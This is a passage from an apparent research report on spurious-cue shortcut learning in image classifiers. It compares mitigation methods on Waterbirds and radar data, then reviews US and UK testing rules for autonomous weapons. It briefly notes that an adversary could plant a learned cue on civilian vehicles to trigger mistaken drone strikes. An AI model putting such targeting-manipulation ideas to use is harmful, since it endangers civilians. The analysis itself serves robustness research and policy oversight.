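The most direct remedy is to collect counterexamples. In the invented set of 1,000 vehicle pictures, the team would need 450 more pictures of trucks on asphalt and 450 more of cars on sand to make the groups equal. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*) built several versions of Waterbirds to measure the benefit. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when the background always matched the bird, 73.8% when it matched in 95% of the pictures and 91.9% when it matched in half of them.

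Masking the background in training pictures helps little if the classifier is then used on pictures with backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on pictures of birds against plain grey. Its accuracy on the worst group was 95.5% for new grey pictures but only 75.2% for pictures with their backgrounds restored, hardly better than after ordinary training. The network had no chance to learn to ignore backgrounds because it had never seen any. A team that masks its training pictures therefore also has to mask the pictures the classifier sees in use, which requires software that can find the object first.

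In radar recognition, the evidence on masking is mixed. Masking helped Shaya's network in new scenes, but *IRASNet* (2024) reports that accuracy fell significantly when networks were trained and tested on images of only the target and its shadow. Shaya's mask was a large square that left some ground visible around each vehicle, while a mask that follows the vehicle's outline may remove some of its weaker echoes.

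Swapping an object's background for a random one leaves a complete picture but breaks the link between background and category. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures of this kind from Xiao and colleagues. The network's accuracy on new swapped pictures had been 86%, and retraining improved it significantly. When the retraining data also included ordinary pictures, the network kept most of its accuracy on those as well.

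Editing can also remove information that the classifier needs. A network trained on Geirhos and colleagues' repainted pictures learned to rely on shape, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.3%, compared with 76.0% for a network trained on those photographs. Training on both the repainted pictures and the photographs raised accuracy to 74.6%, but the network then classified by shape rather than texture only 35% of the time.

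Developers can also generate counterexamples without knowing which cue the classifier relies on. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes one such method, counterfactual knowledge distillation. A generative model alters a training picture until the classifier changes its answer, and a person then judges whether the category has really changed. Suppose the classifier switches from "truck" to "car" because the generator has turned the sand into asphalt. The person says the vehicle is still a truck, and developers add the altered picture to the training set as a truck on asphalt. This can work even if the original data contain no counterexamples.

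### Making rare groups count for more

Reweighting doesn't change the pictures, but gives each group the same total weight in the loss. In the vehicle example, a truck on asphalt would count 19 times as much as a truck on sand. The sand rule's weighted accuracy would then be 50%, while the outline rule's would stay at 90%, so the loss would favor the outline rule.

Subsampling instead discards pictures until every group is the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 pictures. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) still reports 89.1% accuracy on the worst group with this method.

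Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, changes the objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

whereas Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst,

max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

where n_g is the number of examples in group g. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it whenever that group's loss is high. Reweighting sets the weights by group size, which can be a poor guide to difficulty. On the MNLI sentence pairs, with negation as the spurious cue, Sagawa and colleagues obtained a worst-group accuracy of 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with reweighting and 77.7% with Group DRO.

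Like reweighting, Group DRO helps little if the network memorises the counterexamples. On the celebrity photographs, both ordinary training and Group DRO reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group with the usual settings. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the networks from fitting every picture. Accuracy on this rare group fell to 37.8% with ordinary training but rose to 86.7% with Group DRO.

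### Learning from a first model's errors

Labelling the background of every training picture is expensive. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a first model's mistakes instead. They train a network briefly, list the training pictures it gets wrong, and then train a second network, counting each of those pictures several times.

This can work, but it depends on when the mistakes are listed. The two-cue classifier's mistakes after 35 steps are exactly the counterexamples, but after more than 230 steps it makes no mistakes, so the list would be empty. On Waterbirds, the first network's list included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19% of the list, compared with 1.2% of the training set.

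The method still needs background labels in the validation set to find the right settings. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. A validation set of only 119 pictures worked as well as the full one, but with half as many, worst-group accuracy dropped to 76.0%.

If the training data contain no counterexamples, a first model cannot find any. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports results on a version of Waterbirds without counterexamples. Ordinary training reached 46.4% accuracy on the worst group, and Learning from Failure, a related method that uses a biased first model to help train a second, reached 61.5%.

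### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a network combines the features that earlier layers compute into a score for each category. Kirichenko and colleagues suspected that the earlier layers had learned to recognise birds but that the last layer gave the background too much weight. To test this, they showed networks trained on Waterbirds the same kinds of bird against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy was about 94%, even for the network that had seen no counterexamples.

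Their method first trains the whole network normally. It then discards the last layer and fits a new one to a small set in which all groups are the same size. For Waterbirds, they drew ten random balanced subsets from the validation images, fitted the layer to each and averaged the weights. Fitting the new layer takes minutes because the rest of the network stays fixed.

Retraining only the last layer can work only if the earlier layers have learned the intended cue. In a variation on Shah and colleagues' stacked pictures, Kirichenko and colleagues could not accurately identify the vehicles from the network's features when the digit always matched the label, but they could when it matched in 99% of the pictures. A few counterexamples can therefore be enough to make a network learn the harder cue, even if the network does not use that cue much.

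Retraining only the last layer on repainted pictures raised the share of answers that followed shape from 21% to 34%, compared with 81% after training the whole network on them. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve results for the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

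### How much of the improvement comes from tuning

The worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on Waterbirds varies between studies. It was 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' tests, 72.6% in Liu and colleagues' and 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues'. Idrissi and colleagues tested every method with 50 random combinations of settings and five runs of each. Ordinary training then reached 85.5%, compared with 85.6% for Just Train Twice and 87.1% for Group DRO.

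On Waterbirds, much of the apparent benefit of the special methods came from choosing good settings. The differences were larger across four benchmarks, where average worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for ordinary training, 78.8% for subsampling and 80.5% for Group DRO. But every method depended on labels in the validation set, and without them the averages fell by 10 to 24 points.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared methods for coping with unfamiliar environments, such as a new type of picture, on seven datasets. They also found that carefully implemented ordinary training performed as well as the best of these methods. Unfamiliar environments are a harder problem than Waterbirds because the developer has no examples from the new environment and may not know what will change.

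Newer papers do not always compare methods under the same conditions. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026), which also uses Waterbirds, takes competing methods' scores from the original papers where possible instead of rerunning the methods. Different tuning could therefore explain part of any improvement it reports.

### A second cue behind the first

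Suppressing one cue can make a classifier rely more on another. Suppose the two-cue classifier also receives a camera cue, which equals 2y in 90% of the examples and −2y in the rest, regardless of the background. The first step of ordinary training moves the weights for object, background and camera in the ratio 1 to 2.7 to 1.6. A picture with the usual background but a misleading camera cue then has a margin proportional to 1 + 3 × 2.7 − 2 × 1.6 = 5.9, so the classifier classifies it correctly.

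If the team reweights the groups so that the background no longer predicts the label, the ratio becomes 1 to 0 to 1.6. The same picture now has a margin proportional to 1 − 2 × 1.6 = −2.2, so the classifier gets it wrong. The classifier has started to rely on the camera, which predicts the correct label for 90% of the pictures in each background group. Worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 90%, so the team would probably think it had removed the shortcut. Longer training would eventually correct this simple model, because the object cue always predicts the correct label, but a real network could memorise the exceptions instead.

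### Comparisons with very few counterexamples

Most benchmarks contain more counterexamples than a hospital or an army might have. Delzer and Bender built a harder test from four image collections. Each version had 1,000 pictures for training and validation, including eight for training and two for validation in each rare group. Before correction, worst-group accuracy ranged from 1% to 42%. They compared five methods, including Group DRO and last-layer retraining, on these collections and on a smaller medical one.

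Counterfactual knowledge distillation improved the classifiers most consistently. Methods that use explanations of the classifier's answers generally did better than Group DRO and last-layer retraining. One of these explanation-based methods finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that represents the cue and removes it. Most of the methods needed group labels, and SpRAy, which sorts explanation maps into clusters, did not reliably supply them when the cue was complex or the rare groups were tiny. Choosing settings was also unreliable, because the accuracy of a group with two validation pictures can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

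The ranking may not hold elsewhere. The winning method used a network trained on balanced data, instead of a person, to judge the generated pictures, so it had help that the other methods lacked. Last-layer retraining had to use as few as 32 pictures, all of which the network had already seen. Bender was also the lead author of the 2023 paper on the winning method. Delzer and Bender studied one cue at a time, so their results do not show whether the corrected classifiers had switched to another cue.

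Two other comparisons show how much the result depends on the test. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), the improvement was largest on pictures of digits where the link between digit and writing style was the reverse of the one in training, and the best two methods beat ordinary training by about 10%. In *SpurCon* (2026), ordinary training had a higher average accuracy than the paper's method on the ISIC 2020 collection of skin pictures, but it got every picture in its worst group wrong.

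### Classifiers that model the whole picture

An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a category given a picture, p(y | x). A generative classifier estimates the probability of the picture given each category, p(x | y), and chooses the category with the largest p(x | y)p(y). In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) built such classifiers from the kinds of model that generate pictures and text.

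For pictures, generative classifiers can use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. They add noise to the picture, use the model to predict that noise once for each category, and choose the category with the smallest error. For text, they put a marker for each category in front of the passage in turn and choose the category whose marker makes a language model assign the passage the highest probability.

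A generative model is less prone to gradient starvation because it still has to account for the vehicle after learning the background. Li and colleagues measured this on online comments. The updates from common examples soon shrank towards zero in the ordinary model but not in the generative one.

A classifier that learns both cues can still rely on one more than the other. Suppose 95% of trucks and 5% of cars stand on sand, while 99.9% of cars and 0.1% of trucks have a car-like outline. If ground and outline are independent within each type, the probability of seeing sand and a car-like outline together is 0.05 × 0.999 for a car and 0.95 × 0.001 for a truck. The classifier therefore favours "car" by about 53 to 1 when it sees a car with that outline on sand. If the outline is right only 90% of the time, the probabilities become 0.045 and 0.095, and the classifier answers "truck".

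Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on five benchmarks. The shifted score measures accuracy on the worst group for birds, faces and comments; at a new hospital for tissue images; and in the worst region at a later time for satellite images.

| Benchmark | Ordinary, usual test | Ordinary, shifted | Generative, usual test | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
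| Celebrity faces | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Tissue images | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| Online comments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers also scored higher on shifted data than three methods designed to counter shortcuts, although on faces one of these came within half a point. Nobody had to label the cue for training or tuning, and all the networks were trained from scratch instead of being pretrained on ImageNet. Both differences make the scores hard to compare with the earlier Waterbirds results. With pretraining and cue labels, retraining the last layer still gives a higher worst-group accuracy than the generative classifier's 79.4%.

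The image generator had 395 million parameters and the smallest ordinary network had 26 million, but larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds. In the text experiment, Li and colleagues used the same architecture for both approaches, and the generative approach still had higher worst-group accuracy.

Generative classifiers lost accuracy on the usual test for faces and comments, with a drop of 11 points for comments. In simulations with a simple linear version, they did worse than ordinary classifiers on both the usual and the shifted test when the intended cue was noisy, like the less reliable outline in the example. They are also slow, because the model has to process each picture repeatedly for every category. Li and colleagues say the method currently requires an impractical amount of computation, which would matter for a drone that has to classify vehicles in flight.

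### Reducing background reliance in radar images

*Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for radar images that needs no background labels. One network extracts features from the image, and a second assigns them weights that should be high for the vehicle and low for the ground. Training minimises the sum of two losses, one for identifying the vehicle from the original features and one for identifying it from the weighted features.

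On the standard MSTAR test, the method raised the accuracy of VGG16, a common image network, from 92.8% to 98.6%, and the accuracy of a network designed for radar from 98.4% to 99.2%. It also raised VGG16's accuracy from 96.4% to 98.4% when the depression angle changed from 17° to 30°, and from 90.9% to 94.0% on unfamiliar variants of the T-72 tank.

These results do not show that the networks relied less on the background. MSTAR's test images keep the link between ground and vehicle, so a network could raise its score by using the ground more effectively. The second network's loss does not specify which features belong to the vehicle. The network learns only from the vehicle's name, which can also be predicted from the ground.

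Dong and colleagues did not run a test with new backgrounds, which would settle the matter. Shaya cites the method but does not test it on ATRNet-STAR, and no one else appears to have published a test of it on new scenes. Shaya proposes using such a test to compare three other approaches: dimming the background in steps during training, pasting vehicles onto other backgrounds, and penalising attention outside the box around the vehicle. Pasting may be harder with radar images than with photographs, because the vehicle's shadow and some of its echoes depend on the ground where it stood.

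## Testing rules for weapons and how they are changing

In the United States, the main rules on testing weapons that select their own targets are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The current version, from January 2023, requires realistic tests, and further tests when a weapon or its surroundings change, but it sets no maximum error rate and does not mention spurious cues. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision within 90 days. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the revision by early December.

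### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. An opponent in such a test might disguise its vehicles or move them off the usual terrain, which would produce some of the counterexamples that expose a shortcut.

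The rules are meant to prevent unintended engagements, in which a weapon uses force against people or objects that its commanders or operators did not intend to attack. A drone that attacks a tractor because the tractor is on bare soil fits this definition. The directive therefore covers the harm a learned shortcut can do, although it does not mention shortcuts.

Weapons that use AI must also be resilient in real-world settings and against deception, and testers have to verify that the AI is "robust according to design requirements". How developers write those requirements affects whether testing catches a learned shortcut. A classifier that relies on sand could pass if they require only a certain detection rate against tanks in a desert, but would probably fail if they set a limit on false alarms for civilian vehicles on each type of ground.

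After the first operational trials, developers have to test any changes to make sure that critical safety features still work, using simulation where feasible. Before a weapon enters service, there must also be a system for monitoring changes in its environment, data inputs and use. Moving a drone unit from a paved town to a district of bare soil would be such a change. But this monitoring would not reveal a shortcut that had been causing errors in the town all along.

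Some of these rules suit hand-written software better than trained classifiers. The Pentagon's test office can order extra tests for each new "operating state", a status of the system such as searching or tracking. Retraining can change the cue a classifier relies on without adding or removing an operating state, so testers who looked only for new states would miss the change.

Developers must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This would help once someone discovered a shortcut, provided the repaired model also went through testing.

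Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. In the first review, the officials check the test plans and whether the design accounts for risks to non-targets. In the second, they check that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures change substantially after approval.

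Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems are exempt from this senior review, but not from testing.

| Example | Testing rules apply | Senior review required |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds | yes | yes |
| Drone that suggests vehicles and attacks only those an operator selects | yes | no |
| Supervised gun that defends a staffed base against incoming drones | yes | no |
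| Target-ranking software that is not part of a weapon system | no | no |

### What the directive leaves open

The directive requires the under secretary for research to oversee the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it contains no figures. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission. A single limit for all weapons would make little sense, because more false alarms may have to be accepted on a ship under missile attack than on a drone over a town. But testers need a figure for each weapon before they can work out how many trials to run.

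The rules also require no specific check for spurious cues. The closest provisions are a principle that the department will take "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" and a requirement that relevant staff be able to audit and explain the technology. Neither requires testers to show both tanks and tractors on every surface, or to hide the vehicle and measure the remaining accuracy. A developer might try to meet the audit requirement with saliency maps, which can highlight a tag that the network does not use. The department's later guidebooks list terrain and background as factors to vary, but they are not binding.

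The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The separate testing requirements still apply, but officials outside the weapon's programme no longer have to confirm that the testing was adequate, at a time when the programme is probably under pressure to finish quickly.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons relies on the operator to catch errors, which works poorly if the operator sees only the picture that misled the classifier. The boundary of the exemption can also be unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical commander who sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the swarm then searches for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the commander has still selected them. The directive establishes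 that a general class of target, such as a particular model of tank, is too broad to count as an operator's selection, but it does not cover what happens when a properly selected group breaks up. A classifier may then have to identify which vehicles belonged to the group, and a shortcut could lead it to pick a civilian vehicle.

Decision-support software creates a larger gap because the directive covers only weapon systems. A program such as Maven can therefore influence thousands of attacks without clearly falling under it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Its classifiers would then be subject to the testing rules even if a person approved every attack.

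Outsiders also cannot judge how strictly officials apply the rules. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it uses the directive or which weapons have gone through review.

### The order to revise it

Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required annual reviews after that. It also directed national security agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum does not identify those barriers or specify whether they include any of the existing tests.

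Other parts of the memorandum support testing by requiring AI systems to be reliable and robust. It defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". By these definitions, a classifier that recognises trucks by the sand beneath them could be reliable in the desert, but it would not be robust. If the revised directive adopted this definition of robustness, developers would find it harder to justify testing only on data like the training data.

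The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. They may publish these only "where appropriate", so the public may never learn whether the methods include checks for spurious cues. A planned AI test range depends on funding from Congress.

Another provision requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This should help keep the model in use the same as the one testers examined. It also means that a developer who discovers a shortcut will need approval before installing a fix.

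In July, Just Security still described the revision as pending. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a 2 December report on the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons, does not mention a new version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without releasing it. Until a new version is published, the 2023 version is the only public guide to what the department requires.

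### What Congress has proposed

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited human judgement. His six questions covered attacks on friendly forces, civilian harm, manipulation by opponents and communication with allies. He also asked whether the group developing autonomous weapons had its own staff for preventing civilian harm. His first question also covered recommendations from decision-support systems, which the directive does not clearly cover.

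Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. He had received none when he spoke to the news site NOTUS the week after sending the letter, but the deadline had not yet passed.

The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write the existing review process into law and add testing criteria. The Pentagon could then no longer drop the process by revising its own directive. The test office would have to ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions against adaptive opponents, a standard that closely follows the directive's wording.

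Two further provisions could make shortcuts easier to find after a weapon enters service. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets, and the Pentagon would have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If several drones mistook tractors for tanks and operators stopped each attack, one unit might treat its case as an isolated mistake, but an analyst with all the records could notice that every tractor stood on bare soil. The repository could not include false alarms that nobody had recognised as false.

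The committee also adopted substantial parts of another bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). It would have the test office publish standards for AI in autonomous weapons, with benchmarks for reliability and robustness. These benchmarks could make up for the directive's lack of figures, but only if they reported results for separate groups as well as the average.

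The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut funding for the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The military services run most operational tests themselves, so the cut would mainly weaken independent oversight of them. That oversight matters for detecting shortcuts because a programme's own staff may unknowingly choose test conditions that resemble the training data.

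The Senate rules were not yet law in early December. On 8 December the House and Senate each released a version of the defence bill, with differences still to settle (Aviation Week, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*, 2026). *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) describes the House text as final. The research and testing part of that text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has headings on deputy directors for the test office, regional test centres and an alternative route for testing some weapons. None of these headings refers to the Senate's rules for autonomous weapons, though those rules could appear elsewhere in the bill.

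That part of the House bill mentions a "test and evaluation repository", which would list test facilities and other assets across the country, according to the House Armed Services Committee's summary of an earlier draft. The repository might help a team find somewhere to test a drone on unfamiliar terrain, but unlike the Senate's record of incidents, it would not show where other drones had failed.

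Congress's defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The framework could apply to decision-support software as well as weapons. How useful it is for finding shortcuts will depend on whether assessors use new data or repeat the developer's own tests.

### Faster fielding or fuller testing

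The administration argues that slow adoption is itself dangerous. The White House memorandum blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" and warns that competitors are developing autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. It also says that AI can make attacks more precise and reduce harm to civilians. On this view, a long test programme can lead to more deaths if it delays a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than the one in use.

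Opponents' progress lends some support to the argument. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence reports that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. Hegseth has since announced a new military command for autonomous warfare, which Vincent reports should start operating by October 2027. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Republican Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota said that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months and that lawmakers have to consider what adversaries are doing.

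A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the military always keeps a human in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that Directive 3000.09 maintains this. The directive's text requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and allows officials to approve weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. The official may have been describing current practice, but the directive would not prevent that practice from changing.

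Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried than Gallego. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliable weapons. Commanders do have a strong interest in weapons that work, though this is a better safeguard against missed targets than against false alarms. They would soon notice a drone that ignored enemy tanks, but may not notice one that mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, because mistaken strikes are much harder to uncover.

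Gallego argues for fuller testing partly on military grounds. He warns that an opponent could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into attacking civilians or allied troops, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. A shortcut would make such manipulation easier, because an opponent could plant the cue on civilian vehicles without breaking into the drone's software.

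The two positions conflict most over tests meant to prove that errors are rare, which can take tens of thousands of trials. They need not conflict over a first search for severe shortcuts, which takes only a few trials in each combination of conditions. A faster process could keep that search and restrict the weapon to the conditions in which it passed, while testing continues in others. This would still delay deployment somewhat, and commanders would have to respect the restrictions.

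In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a similar disagreement. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough for such weapons, though he accepted that the weapons might become important for national defence. The Pentagon demanded to use the model for all lawful purposes. It said it did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions.

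The dispute was about both reliability and authority. Tests could show how often a weapon controlled by Claude attacked the wrong target in given conditions, but not whether the supplier or the government should decide when that error rate is low enough. NSPM-11 later favored the government on authority. It forbids arrangements that let a company block the use of an AI system the military depends on, and directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with temporary exceptions. Evaluating Amodei's claim about reliability would still require test results for the particular model and task.

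### British rules, legal reviews and the Geneva talks

The British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. Its rules apply to AI across the armed forces, not only in weapons, so they cover decision-support software more clearly than the American directive does. They put into practice principles the ministry adopted in 2022, which require the people responsible for a system to act to reduce unexpected or unintended bias and require the system to be demonstrably reliable and robust. Like Directive 3000.09, JSP 936 sets no general limit on errors.

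Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Britain is bound by this rule. The United States is not, but its Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews before formal development and again before a weapon enters service. Article 36 does not prescribe technical tests, so a lawyer judging whether a weapon can distinguish military from civilian targets depends on the testers' results. If the tests did not separate a spurious cue from the target category, the lawyer could approve a classifier that relies on that cue.

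Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 they agreed on guiding principles, one of which makes risk assessment part of designing, developing, testing and deploying such weapons. The principles are not binding and do not specify how to test for bias or unfamiliar conditions. The United Nations had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026. In July, Just Security wrote that governments had not achieved the main goals of the talks, partly because they still disagreed about which weapons count as autonomous. The negotiators were due to report to a review conference in November.
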